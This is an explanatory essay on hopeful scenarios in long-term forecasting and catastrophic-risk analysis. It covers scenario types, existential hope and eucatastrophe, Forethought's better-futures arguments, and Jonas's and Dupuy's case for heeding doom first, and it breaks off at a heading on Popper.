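# Hopeful scenarios in long-term forecasting and risk analysis

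## What does it mean to imagine a hopeful future on purpose?

A hopeful scenario is an account of how the future could go well, including the steps that lead from the present to the good outcome. Governments, armies, companies and research institutes have written scenarios since the mid-twentieth century, often to prepare for things they wanted to avoid. This focus is especially strong among people who study catastrophic risk (events that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently wreck civilisation), and most of the futures they describe in detail go terribly wrong. Some researchers think this is a mistake and that somebody should also describe success in the same detail. Others think the bad cases deserve nearly all the attention, or that pleasant stories about the future make people careless.

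To follow that argument, we need to make a few distinctions. People use "prediction", "scenario" and "vision" almost interchangeably, and they often mistake hope for the belief that things will turn out fine.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, usually with a probability. An example is "There is a 60% chance that a major regulator approves a vaccine platform by the end of 2035." A vaccine platform is a standard production process in which developers change only the part that matches a new virus, so that a vaccine takes weeks instead of many months. In January 2036 anyone can look up whether the forecast came true. One result is little evidence of whether 60% was the right figure, but if a forecaster makes a few hundred such statements, others can check whether the things given a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time.

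A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold, and it need not be likely. The UN's panel of climate scientists, the IPCC (2023), calls scenarios plausible descriptions based on a consistent set of assumptions, and "neither predictions nor forecasts".

In an exploratory scenario, the writer starts from the present and asks what could happen, without recommending anything. One writer might suppose that current research succeeds and the platform arrives in 2035. Rich countries buy up the first two years of output. When a new strain of influenza appears in 2037, the factories deliver in eight weeks, but then half of the countries that need doses run out of cold storage. Another writer, starting from the same place, might have governments grow so confident in the platform that they cut the budgets of the laboratories that watch for outbreaks, and find the next virus a month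 late.

A prescriptive scenario (futures researchers usually say "normative") shows what its writer thinks should happen and how. The writer might begin in 2040, with a new virus spreading and every country able to vaccinate its health workers within a hundred days. For that to be true, somebody must have paid for factories that stand idle between outbreaks. Regulators must have agreed beforehand on which trials they would accept, and rich countries must have signed away a share of the early doses at a time when they lost nothing by doing so. Hopeful scenarios are usually of this type, although an exploratory scenario can end well too. Nobody can mark such a story right or wrong as they would a forecast, but a critic can doubt that the steps would work or, separately, that the goal is worth wanting.

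In the best-known classification of scenarios, *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) sort them by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. They count forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, but acknowledge that some of the people who first developed scenarios would have refused. Keeping the two terms separate is useful because readers easily mistake a vivid story for a prediction. One study can contain several types of scenario, and Aalto University advises students in its teaching material on futures methods to treat the types as rough landmarks.

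Calling a scenario exploratory doesn't make it neutral, either. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 papers, repeats an older warning that scenarios are "always selective and political". Whoever wrote the story about the missing cold storage chose to write about that rather than, say, people refusing the vaccine.

### Possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures

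Futures researchers also sort futures into classes. Roy Amara wrote in the 1970s and 1980s about possible, probable and preferable futures, Norman Henchey added "plausible" in 1978, and others later drew the classes as a cone that widens from the present. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) gives the version most people now encounter and assigns a verb to each class.

Possible futures *might* happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet but someone might acquire. Voros's example is the warp drive; a single vaccine against every virus, including ones that don't exist yet, would probably belong here too. Plausible futures *could* happen given the current understanding of physics and how societies work, and the eight-week vaccine platform may be one. Probable futures are *likely to* happen, usually because current trends lead to them. Each class is a subset of the one before it,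 so a probable future is also plausible and possible.

Preferable futures are those people think *should* happen. This class doesn't nest with the others because it rests on a value judgement, while they rest mostly on judgements of fact. A preferable future can therefore lie anywhere in the cone, from the course the world is already on to something most people would find ridiculous. For example, a future in which rich countries get the first doses may be probable, but many people wouldn't prefer it. A hopeful scenario describes a future that is both preferable and plausible, but not necessarily probable.

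All of these are opinions that people hold at a particular moment, and they can change. Voros gives the example of the Moon landing, which went through most of the classes, from ridiculous to expected, before it became history. He also added a class of "preposterous" futures outside the possible ones, partly because some people refuse, at times vehemently, even to consider certain ideas. Someone who dismisses a good outcome as preposterous may therefore be right about it, or may only be unwilling to consider it.

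John Verdon, one of Voros's readers, objected to the class of probable futures. He argued that a probability makes sense only when the full range of outcomes is known in advance, as with a die, and that consultants who put numbers on the future make those numbers up. Forecasters can reasonably reply that a probability can express how confident a person is, and that a long enough record shows whether the confidence was justified. This reply works better for next year's elections than for one-off events decades away, which include most catastrophes.

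### Hope, optimism and wishful thinking

On the standard philosophical account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hope* (2017), to hope for something is to want it and believe it possible. The philosopher Michael Milona adds the usual qualification that the person must not be certain either way. In his example, one can wish to chat with Socrates but can't hope to. Nor does anyone hope that the sun will rise. Optimism also requires thinking the outcome more likely than not, or at least more likely than the evidence leads other people to think. A patient who fully expects to die can still hope for a miraculous cure, but optimism in that case would be an error.

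Wishful thinking is believing something because one wants it to be true. The fault is in the reason for the belief, so a wishful thinker can turn out to be right.

The vaccine story shows how hope, optimism and wishful thinking differ. If it needs five things to go well, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8^5). The good ending is somewhat likelier than that, because the world might reach it by another route. Somebody who accepts the 33% and works on the cold storage is hopeful without being an optimist, whereas wanting the result so badly that every 80% starts to feel like a certainty is wishful thinking.

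The standard account of hope is incomplete, because people can want something, believe it possible, and still despair of it or do nothing about it. Some philosophers therefore add that a hopeful person must see a way the outcome could come about. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas had already required that the object of hope be difficult to get as well as possible. He thought such hope could move people to effort because it includes knowledge of the difficulty. People who defend hopeful scenarios mean something similar, that a good outcome is possible, that there is a route to it, and that the route is worth some work. Aquinas also observed that inexperience and drink make people hopeful by hiding the obstacles from them.

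Hope can easily turn into wishful thinking in practice, even when the distinction is clear in theory. In *Finding Hope*, Milona credits hope with fuelling many of humanity's greatest achievements, but warns that it also inclines people to wishful thinking and can leave them stuck in fantasies of a future that never comes.

### A short history

The idea that images of the future have effects of their own comes mainly from Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist who narrowly escaped the Holocaust. His two-volume history of the West's images of its future came out in Dutch in 1955 and in Elise Boulding's English translation, *The Image of the Future*, in 1961 (SF Encyclopedia, *Polak, Fred*). Polak argued that the past pushes a society forward while its idealistic images of the future pull it, according to Kelker's summary in *A Feeling for the Future* (1996). He studied Mediterranean and West European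 cultures and matched their rise and fall to the strength of those images.

Polak distinguished two beliefs that people usually call "optimism". One is that existence itself is good, and the other is that people can change their fate. Someone who believes in predestination, for example, may think the world is good but see no way to change it. Polak concluded that a culture needs both a positive vision and considerable belief in human influence, and he was alarmed to find neither in the 1950s. He cited existentialism, atonal music and paintings without perspective as evidence.

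Polak's thesis is hard to test. A flourishing society has reason to picture a bright future, so the images could be a result of its success rather than the cause. A historian who already knows which civilisations flourished can also find fitting images for nearly any of them. Kelker raises another doubt. Politicians have become good at producing positive visions on demand, but most of these fail to move anyone, which suggests that the image itself may not be what drives change. Polak also thought that some visions could do harm. In Kelker's summary, ideals that people narrowed to a particular race or nation turned into ideology and contributed to the catastrophes of two world wars.

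Meanwhile, a quite different tradition was developing in the United States. Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's research arm, in 1947 and became known for analysing nuclear war. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes how Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* follows hypothetical wars beyond the missile exchange to the casualty counts and how survivors would live and rebuild. One passage proposes labelling food by how radioactive it is and giving the most contaminated food to the elderly, because they would die of other causes before developing cancer. Kahn thought that people could not predict the future but could plan for it better. Kahn also believed that survivors of these horrible scenarios could go on to lead normal and even happy lives, which offended many readers more than the death tolls did. In 1961 Kahn and two colleagues founded the Hudson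 Institute. The institute's *History & Values* recounts how Kahn and Anthony Wiener extrapolated peacetime trends there in *The Year 2000*.

The two traditions were connected. *Midwives of the future*, a chapter on the intellectuals who revived utopian thought about the future after the war, groups Hasan Ozbekhan, a former RAND systems theorist, with Polak and the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Elise Boulding.

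Boulding turned Polak's thesis into a practical exercise, prompted by a gap in work on disarmament. Economists in the 1960s had shown that the United States could disarm without severe economic disruption, but Boulding complained in *A Disarmed World* that neither scholars nor activists could give a coherent and believable picture of what a disarmed American society would be like. From the late 1970s, Boulding and Warren Ziegler ran workshops in which participants imagined a world at peace thirty years in the future and then worked out how it had come about. In *A Journey into the Future*, Boulding (2002) reports that the workshops "actually empowered people in their peace activism".

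The same essay describes a session in which inmates of a Massachusetts prison imagined the year 2010 and "remembered" the decade before it. They described a successor to the United Nations, the end of the arms budget and contact with beings from outer space. They then promised mostly to find inner peace, keep studying and help other people. Boulding found this moving, and it is, but the promises are very far removed from the imagined world. The report of empowerment is also the impression of the person who designed the workshops, and there was no comparison group. *Image and action in peace building*, a paper on three such groups, is more cautious. It reports that all three produced positive images, but leaves open questions about the part such workshops should play in the peace movement.

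The idea reached research on catastrophic risk in 2015, in a four-page report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute called *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. While defining existential risk, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) also named its opposite, existential hope, which is the chance of an event that makes the expected future much better. They didn't write a scenario or run a workshop, but they hoped the term would help people judge better what to do.

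Scenarios in general have since become more common in research on new technology. Barnett and colleagues found an average of two computing papers a year that used them between 2015 and 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers they found, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later.

### Better analysis or more action

People who defend hopeful scenarios tend to conflate two claims, one about analysis and one about action. Cotton-Barratt and Ord claimed that a person who writes down a good outcome and the steps towards it will understand the problem better, perhaps by noticing that a step is missing or that an opportunity is about to close. A test would compare the plans or judgements of analysts who had done the exercise with those of analysts who had not. Boulding claimed that people who can picture a good future will act on it, supposedly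 by campaigning, giving money or persisting for longer. A test of that claim would look at what they go on to do.

Imagining a hopeful future can help people analyse a plan or motivate them to act, and it can do one without the other. A health ministry might learn from a dry scenario that its plan lacks cold storage, even if the scenario inspires nobody. A beautiful film might bring thousands of people into the streets to support a plan that fails at the second step. Barnett and colleagues list five purposes for which computing researchers use scenarios, and the list includes both functions. Anticipating threats is analysis, while empowering marginalised groups to imagine their own technology is at least partly about getting people to act.

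The objections divide in the same way. The most common is that hope makes people complacent. A later Farsight essay on hope in a time of overlapping crises takes this objection seriously but sides with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. Freire, whom the military regime drove into exile after the 1964 coup, held that hope is necessary but not enough, and that it matters only when people combine it with reflection and action. Because this objection is about motivation, experiments on motivation could do much to settle it. They would not address the other objection, that good futures are too vague or too far-fetched for an analyst to learn anything from them.

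## Why would someone who studies catastrophe also need good scenarios?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord came across the idea of existential hope while looking for a definition of existential risk that would handle awkward cases. The two ideas are connected because anyone who says how bad a catastrophe would be has already made some estimate of how good the future could otherwise have been.

### Three definitions of existential catastrophe

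An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but it is hard to decide which events count as one. The simplest answer is any event that leaves humanity without living descendants. An asteroid that kills everyone qualifies. But suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and watches people so closely that nobody can rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this picks the wrong event, because the regime had already done most of the damage and something was bound to kill everyone eventually.

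Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, has a wider definition that covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. By this definition, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, which seems right. But the definition runs into trouble if humanity has even a slight chance of escaping the regime. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss wasn't permanent after all. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out something that people should try to prevent for exactly the same reasons.

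This depends on what "potential" means. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining it as the value of the best future still possible. A regime with a 1% chance of collapse would then destroy no potential, since the best future would still be possible. Even extinction might not destroy any, because physics allows a minuscule chance that a random fluctuation recreates everyone. Under this definition, potential can also fall but never rise, which would leave no room for existential hope.

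Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world.

Suppose a long, flourishing future is worth 100, and extinction and life under the regime are both worth 0. If humanity starts with an 80% chance of flourishing, the expected value of its future is 80. The regime then takes over, leaving a 5% chance that people escape and recover their old prospects. The expected value is now 4 (0.05 × 80). The takeover has destroyed 95% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If the last chance of escape disappears, the expected value falls to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe.

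The first of these losses is 76 points and the second only 4, but both count because the definition depends on the fraction lost. This works for classifying events, but someone choosing which loss to spend money preventing should compare the points lost and the chance that the money would make a difference.

The definition also leaves open how large a "large fraction" is (Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would be reasonable too) and which kind of probability to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, while Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports, which creates a puzzle. Suppose only the dictators know that nobody can ever remove them, and one day everyone else finds out. Expected value, judged by the evidence, collapses that day, although the discovery did no damage. Greaves's solution is to consider what an event would cause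 and ignore what it would merely reveal. The same should apply to good news. If astronomers find that an asteroid will miss, people can relax, but the finding hasn't made the future any better.

### Existential hope

If people escape from the regime, the expected value rises from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, adapting J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better near the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

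Their main historical example is the origin of life, perhaps followed by multicellular life and intelligence. These may be "great filters", the economist Robin Hanson's term for steps towards an advanced civilisation that very few planets get past. Greaves adds the industrial revolution and, among possible future examples, the settlement of space and advanced AI that turns out to be friendly.

One could describe all of this in Bostrom's terms, since failing to reach the best possible future is a loss of potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that, but point out that people find events easier to think about than non-events. If life never starts on a planet where it could have, saying that the planet missed a eucatastrophe is much clearer than saying that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

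Greaves uses a simple model to test whether the new concept changes what anyone should do. To illustrate its structure with invented numbers, suppose the future is worth 100 if some good thing happens, 10 if it doesn't, and 0 if there is extinction. How much each result changes the expected value depends on how likely success was beforehand.

| Chance of success beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Change if it succeeds | Change if it fails |
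|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98.2 | +1.8 | −88.2 |
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 2% | 11.8 | +88.2 | −1.8 |

In the middle row, success is a eucatastrophe and failure is a catastrophe. Making success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope, so having two terms adds little. The distinction matters in the other rows. When success is nearly certain, only failure would change much, so the concept of existential risk covers everything that matters. When success is very unlikely, failure is the expected outcome, and someone who looks only for catastrophes will find nothing to work on. Existential hope is therefore most useful to people who are pessimistic about the future, though I expect most people would guess the opposite.

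Greaves also notes that people don't usually count the absence of something as an event. The first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, and possibly a eucatastrophe, but never settling another planet would not be an event.

Greaves is less convinced by the practical advice in the 2015 report. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that people trying to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes are already working on existential hope. But if what comes is another threat, preparing for it reduces existential risk. Greaves leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people can do much to bring about. The definition doesn't settle that question, but a hopeful scenario might help, because its writer has to name the event and explain how people cause it.

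SJ Beard, a philosopher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), uses "existential hope" in a less mathematical sense. In *Existential Hope* (2025), Beard argues that people face an epidemic of anxiety as well as the threats themselves, and that the future depends on people escaping a sense of individual powerlessness and discovering hopes they share. According to CSER's summary of one of Beard's talks, thinking about opportunities draws attention to what needs to change and how each person could contribute.

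Cherry (2025), in *Book review* for the Church Times, describes this hope as the product of courage to face the problems, curiosity to understand them and enough compassion to want to solve them with other people. It has little to do with cheerfulness. The book also criticises heroic action and utopias, and one chapter is titled "Utopia is a Dangerous Place", so Beard's case does not support designing a perfect society and trying to bring it about.

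Much of Beard's hope is that humanity will use its foresight to avoid destroying itself. In the 2015 report's terms, this is mostly a reduction in existential risk. Beard adds the claim that hope changes what people notice and whether they feel able to act, which combines two of the four arguments below.

### A plan needs a target

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Viatopia* (2026) that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described a good world that could follow. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every task. Without a description of a good world to aim for, Forethought argues, markets and rivalry between states will determine the outcome, and there is little reason to expect a good one.

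One objection is that people can work to avoid a disaster without knowing what future they want instead. The campaign against smallpox, for example, needed only the goal of ending all cases, not a picture of a good society. The philosopher Karl Popper defended a general version of this approach, which he called piecemeal engineering, in which people find the most urgent problems and solve them one by one. It also spares anyone from having to design a utopia, and most past utopias look dreadful to later generations.

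Forethought argues that tackling the most urgent problem first breaks down when many huge problems arrive together and their solutions conflict. For example, governments could speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain time for security and coordination. Someone who asks only which problem is most urgent may take the quick gain at the expense of the long term. As an alternative to both utopia and piecemeal repair, Forethought proposes "viatopia", a state of society from which people could go on to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Aiming for viatopia is like heading for higher ground to look around when lost in the wilderness, which travellers can do without knowing where they should end up.

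A viatopia might include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and institutions that keep many futures open and let better arguments win over time. But abundance and low risk conflict when the question is whether to speed up or slow down. Somebody still has to say how much of one to give up for the other, and in what order to pursue them. The argument does show that fixing problems one at a time isn't enough when the problems compete, but the target has to be specific enough to settle at least some of those conflicts.

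### Avoiding disaster does not choose among the surviving futures

A world government that abolished privacy might prevent every engineered pandemic, and a network of good laboratories and fast vaccines might too. If the only question is whether humanity survives, the two policies could score the same, but most people would strongly prefer one to the other.

The importance of good scenarios depends on how much the futures in which humanity survives differ in value. Under Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, people who want to improve the long-term future should concentrate overwhelmingly on reducing existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, reply that this assumes nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. They think many will fall in between, partly because different groups may divide up the future's resources and use them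 differently. They answer the objection that the effects of everything except survival fade over time by arguing that values, institutions and shares of resources might become permanently fixed this century.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the value of the future as S × F. S is the probability that nothing this century makes a nearly worthless future inevitable, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. As an illustration, the report sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which gives 8% of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk to survival would raise that to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%. At these values, one extra percentage point of F adds eight times as much value as one extra point of S.

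According to the report, someone who prevents a catastrophe should also expect to have saved a worse future than the average one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they saved the badly run world, because such catastrophes are 19 times as common there. The expected F is then 1.9%. The report acknowledges that the correlation between risk and F could run the other way in some cases.

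The eightfold advantage comes entirely from the guess that F is low. With S at 65% and F at 50%, which the report also considers reasonable, a point of F is worth only 1.3 times as much as a point of S. A future with a low F could still be a good one. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a world radically better than today's might achieve only a small fraction of the best feasible value.

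It may also be much harder to improve F than S. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but many governments would have to agree on rules for settling space or for the rights of AI systems. Some of this work might also take years to have an effect, and superintelligence could already exist by then. Forethought thinks that if its case fails, this difficulty is probably why. David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, thinks the case does fail for this reason, because long-term trajectories are complex and there is little evidence about which interventions would reliably improve them.

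I find the basic point hard to deny all the same.

Two policies can protect survival equally well but lead to very different worlds, and choosing between them requires some description of those worlds. Manheim's objection could still be right, because it is about where to spend the next hour or million dollars.

### Writing out success exposes missing steps

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in fifteen years. A writer who imagines a spacecraft pushing it off course has to explain how. A gradual push moves the predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface before moving it off the planet, so if the mission stops halfway, the asteroid may land on a country it would otherwise have missed. The success story therefore needs an agreement about who may launch and who pays if the push falls short, and governments would find it much easier to sign one before they knew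 whose territory was at stake. A writer who begins with the impact and goes on to the famine doesn't have to consider the risks of deflection or the need for an agreement.

An analyst could also expose the same gap with a failure story, by assuming that the mission went wrong and asking why. But one broken step is enough to explain a failure, whereas the writer of a success story has to look at every step, because success depends on all of them. Failure stories also work best when a plan already exists, so if nobody has one, somebody first has to write an account of how things could go right.

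A hopeful scenario loses its benefit if the writer doesn't explain how the difficult steps happen. A sentence like "Governments reach an agreement" can hide the step most likely to fail. Some researchers therefore use scenario scrutiny, in which they test a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story of its success.

### People join work that has an attractive aim

The fourth argument is that people will give more time, money and talent to building something good than to preventing something terrible. Unlike the other three, it is mainly an empirical claim about behaviour and still needs testing. Beard's worry about powerlessness makes it plausible, since someone who sees only threats may conclude that nothing they do will help.

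One reason to doubt this comes from Forethought's own case for better futures. Using the US government's value of around $10 million per statistical life, Forethought calculates that Americans would collectively be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. It sees no comparable demand for, say, putting the resources of other solar systems to their best use. If this is right, the wish to stay alive draws far more support than the wish for a wonderful distant future. But Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend such sums, so the calculation is weak evidence about which message would get people to act.

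An attractive aim could also draw people into the wrong work. An engineer who reads about AI curing every disease might join whichever company promises to do it soonest, rather than a project to make AI safe.

### An invented example: ban, licence or race

This example and its numbers are invented. A government must decide what to do about engineered microbes that eat plastic waste. It can ban them, license a few inspected laboratories to use them, or race to release them everywhere. Nobody knows how the microbes will behave outdoors. There is a 10% chance of disaster, a 60% chance of an ordinary result, and a 30% chance of a great benefit. In the disaster, the microbes spread and start eating cables and hospital equipment. For simplicity, the choice of policy affects the size of the gains and losses but not these probabilities.

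| Policy | Disaster (0.1) | Ordinary (0.6) | Great benefit (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence | −20 | 5 | 40 | 13 |
| Race | −100 | 10 | 50 | 11 |

The licence's expected value is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 = −2 + 3 + 12 = 13. The race's is −10 + 6 + 15 = 11.

An adviser who looks only at the disaster column recommends the ban, because 0 is better than −20 or −100. Another who looks only at the great benefit column recommends the race. The licence is the best policy only when the government weighs all three columns. Both advisers could write accurate, carefully researched scenarios and still give worse advice than someone with a rough sketch of all the cases.

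The good scenario also affects how much danger is worth accepting. If the government counts the great benefit, the licence gains 15 points from the two better states, so the ban has the higher expected value only if the licence's loss in the disaster state exceeds 150 (0.1 × 150 = 15). If the government treated the great benefit as an ordinary result, the licence would gain only 4.5 points from those states, and the ban would have the higher expected value once the loss exceeded 45.

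Beating the licence isn't quite enough for the ban to win, because the race is still an option. Suppose the disaster turns out to be worse than anyone thought, and adds the same number of points to the loss under both policies. When the licence's loss reaches 150, the race's loss is 230 and its expected value is −2. Beyond that point the ban is the best of the three. (If only the licence's loss grew, the race would overtake it at 40, but it would be strange for inspected laboratories to become more dangerous while a free-for-all stayed the same.)

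Setting a loss of 150 against a benefit of 40 could greatly understate an existential catastrophe. When the possible loss is the whole future, even a very attractive scenario may not outweigh it. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that in such cases the bad prognosis should take priority over the good one.

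## Why do some thinkers give the bad scenarios priority?

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas makes the fullest argument for heeding predictions of bad outcomes first. The book came out in German in 1979 under a title that means "the principle of responsibility". In the last chapter, Jonas attacks the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who had defended utopian thinking twenty years earlier in the three-volume *The Principle of Hope*. *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) describes the influence of Jonas's book on the German Greens and quotes his recollection that members of every party invoked his name in parliament.

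### Jonas's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. People recognise evils more easily than goods.
2. New technology can put everything at stake, and nobody can reliably predict its long-term effects.
3. Nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity in order to improve things.
4. So when predictions conflict, people should heed the prophecy of doom before the prophecy of bliss.

Jonas calls evil "infinitely easier" to perceive than good, because people notice it even when they aren't looking for it, and differences of taste matter less in judging it. Two neighbours who disagree about what makes a good town will still agree that a fire destroying it would be bad. People also learn what they value through fear, since they often notice how much something matters only when they might lose it. Jonas calls this method the heuristics of fear. A heuristic is usually a rough shortcut for deciding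 quickly, but Ferguson thinks Jonas also had in mind the Greek root, which means "to discover".

A parent feels afraid without trying when a child runs into the road, but hardly anyone feels afraid for people who will live two hundred years from now. Jonas therefore says we have a duty to imagine distant disasters vividly enough to feel something about them. This weakens the first step, because a distant evil that takes effort to imagine isn't forcing itself on people, and it may be no easier to perceive than a distant good. The claim about agreement holds up better, because people who want quite different futures can still agree that poisoned seas would be bad.

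The second step is about scale. Earlier moral philosophers mostly considered how people's actions affect those around them in ways they could foresee. The effects of modern technology reach much further, and many small decisions, each harmless, can together change the whole planet. Jonas wrote during the Cold War but worried less about nuclear war than about pollution and exhausted resources, because somebody has to decide to launch the missiles, whereas industrial societies can ruin the planet by carrying on as usual. He treats the uncertainty of such long-term effects as the reason for his rule rather than a reason to ignore them, in a passage that the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Textblatt SS 2018* (2018) gives in the original German.

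The third step forbids gambling with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", a phrase of Jonas's that *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes in the Claremont Review of Books. Jonas doesn't ask people to stop driving, though every driver gambles a little with other people's lives. He includes "essence" because he doesn't think survival is enough. If future people had lost their dignity and didn't mind, he thinks their failure to protest would be the gravest accusation of all. He answers the objection that people who don't exist yet have no rights by replying that parents owe care to a newborn who can give them nothing in return. The comparison is imperfect because the newborn already exists, but it shows that a duty needn't be part of an exchange.

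Jonas holds that a leader may never risk everything to make a tolerable life better, but may sometimes do so to prevent a still greater evil.

Jonas's rule goes well beyond the precautionary principle, the legal rule that governments may act against a serious environmental risk before the science is settled. A regulator following that principle might suspend a pesticide, order more studies, weigh the costs and lift the suspension when the results come in. Jonas thought the uncertainty about the most powerful technologies would never go away. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand Guillaume, 2019) explains that his rule applies whenever the worst case is possible, however unlikely it is.

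### How far the rule reaches

People who heed the bad prediction first can still write a good scenario afterward. Jonas calls fear "an extremely useful first word" but denies that it is the last one, and he concedes that what people fear most isn't always what most deserves fear. In the book's closing lines, he admits to being one-sided and defends this with Aristotle's advice that people should lean away from whichever fault they are more prone to. He thought industrial societies were prone to trusting progress too much. For readers who spend their working lives on extinction, following the same advice might mean considering a few more good scenarios.

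The rule also gives no way to choose between two options that both avoid disaster, such as banning the plastic-eating microbes and licensing a version that can't survive outside a sealed tank. Jonas could accept this limit, because he never claimed that avoiding the worst was the whole of ethics.

Jonas has a harder problem when every option carries some chance of disaster. Suppose a government could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. One scientist describes how the spraying could disrupt the rains, cause a world famine and start a war that nobody survives. Another describes an equally terrible outcome if the planet keeps warming. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to reject an option, the government must reject both, yet it has to do one or the other. The exception for preventing a greater evil doesn't help, since both sides can appeal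 to it. To choose, the government has to ask which disaster is more likely, the question Jonas's rule was meant to avoid.

Ferguson also objects that Jonas doesn't say who should be afraid, or how much, and so seems to ask the same of a small child as of a minister. Fear can also turn into despair or denial, and Jonas gives little guidance on how to turn it into useful action. The most serious objection is that Jonas thought survival might require a temporary loss of freedom, and that a well-informed tyranny with good intentions might be better suited to the task than liberal democracy. In his memoirs he complains that Karl Popper publicly accused him of authoritarianism, and then more or less repeats the view. Ferguson mentions that Nathan Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the passages on tyranny as another use of fear, meant to make people act before tyranny becomes the only practical choice.

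Even so, Jonas's own rule of giving bad predictions priority counts against the tyranny. A temporary dictatorship might become permanent, and a permanent one could destroy the "essence" that he wanted to protect.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

Jonas knew that a successful warning looks like a mistake. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, and he thought it deeply unfair to laugh at alarmists afterwards because things had turned out all right. If an engineer announces that a dam will burst and the town repairs it in response, the prediction turns out to be false because the warning worked.

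In *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022, first published in French in 2002), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that people fail to prevent disasters they know about because they picture the future as a set of branches. Some branches avoid the disaster, so acting never seems urgent. He proposes an approach he calls enlightened doomsaying, in which people treat the disaster as a real and fixed part of the future. They would imagine themselves living after it and ask what they could have done to prevent it.

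This leads to a puzzle, because there is no point in trying to prevent a disaster that is certain, and if people do prevent it, it was never certain and they acted on a false belief. Dupuy illustrates this with Jonah, the biblical prophet who fled when God told him to announce the destruction of Nineveh. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah foresaw that the people would repent and that God would spare them, which would make him a false prophet. Dupuy wants a kind of prophecy that could stay true and still help people escape.

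Dupuy's solution is that the disaster keeps a kind of reality even when it doesn't happen. In a passage that *Reasoning the Disaster* (Simmons, 2016) uses as an epigraph, he says it "will forever remain true that it could have taken place". This is correct, but someone who thinks of the future as branching can say the same about the dam. It is also a much weaker statement than "the dam will burst", which was supposed to make people act.

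A simpler answer to the logical puzzle is for the engineer to say that the dam will burst unless the town repairs it. The repair doesn't make that statement false, and other engineers can check it against similar dams that nobody repaired.

Dupuy could reply that people ignore this kind of conditional warning. He may be right, but that is a claim about psychology, and experiments on fear can test it better than a theory of time can. Announcing doom as certain also erodes trust. If a town has been told ten times that its dams will certainly fail, and they have held each time, it will probably ignore the eleventh warning, even if the first ten were the reason the dams held.

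Delannoy, who reviewed the French edition for the journal *Futuribles*, recommended it especially to people who study possible futures, because they tend to resist the idea that the worst is bound to happen. But they could use Dupuy's exercise without accepting his view of time. Boulding's workshops had already asked people to imagine themselves in a peaceful future and "remember" how it came about. Dupuy's exercise takes the same form but ends in disaster, and one group could do both in an afternoon.

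Dupuy also warns, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, that a growing sense of responsibility for the world may feed the same arrogance that put the world in danger. This worry applies to hopeful scenarios at least as much as to frightening ones. For example, a story in which a few brilliant people save everyone could easily feed the arrogance of readers who think they are those people.

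### Popper's case against blueprints

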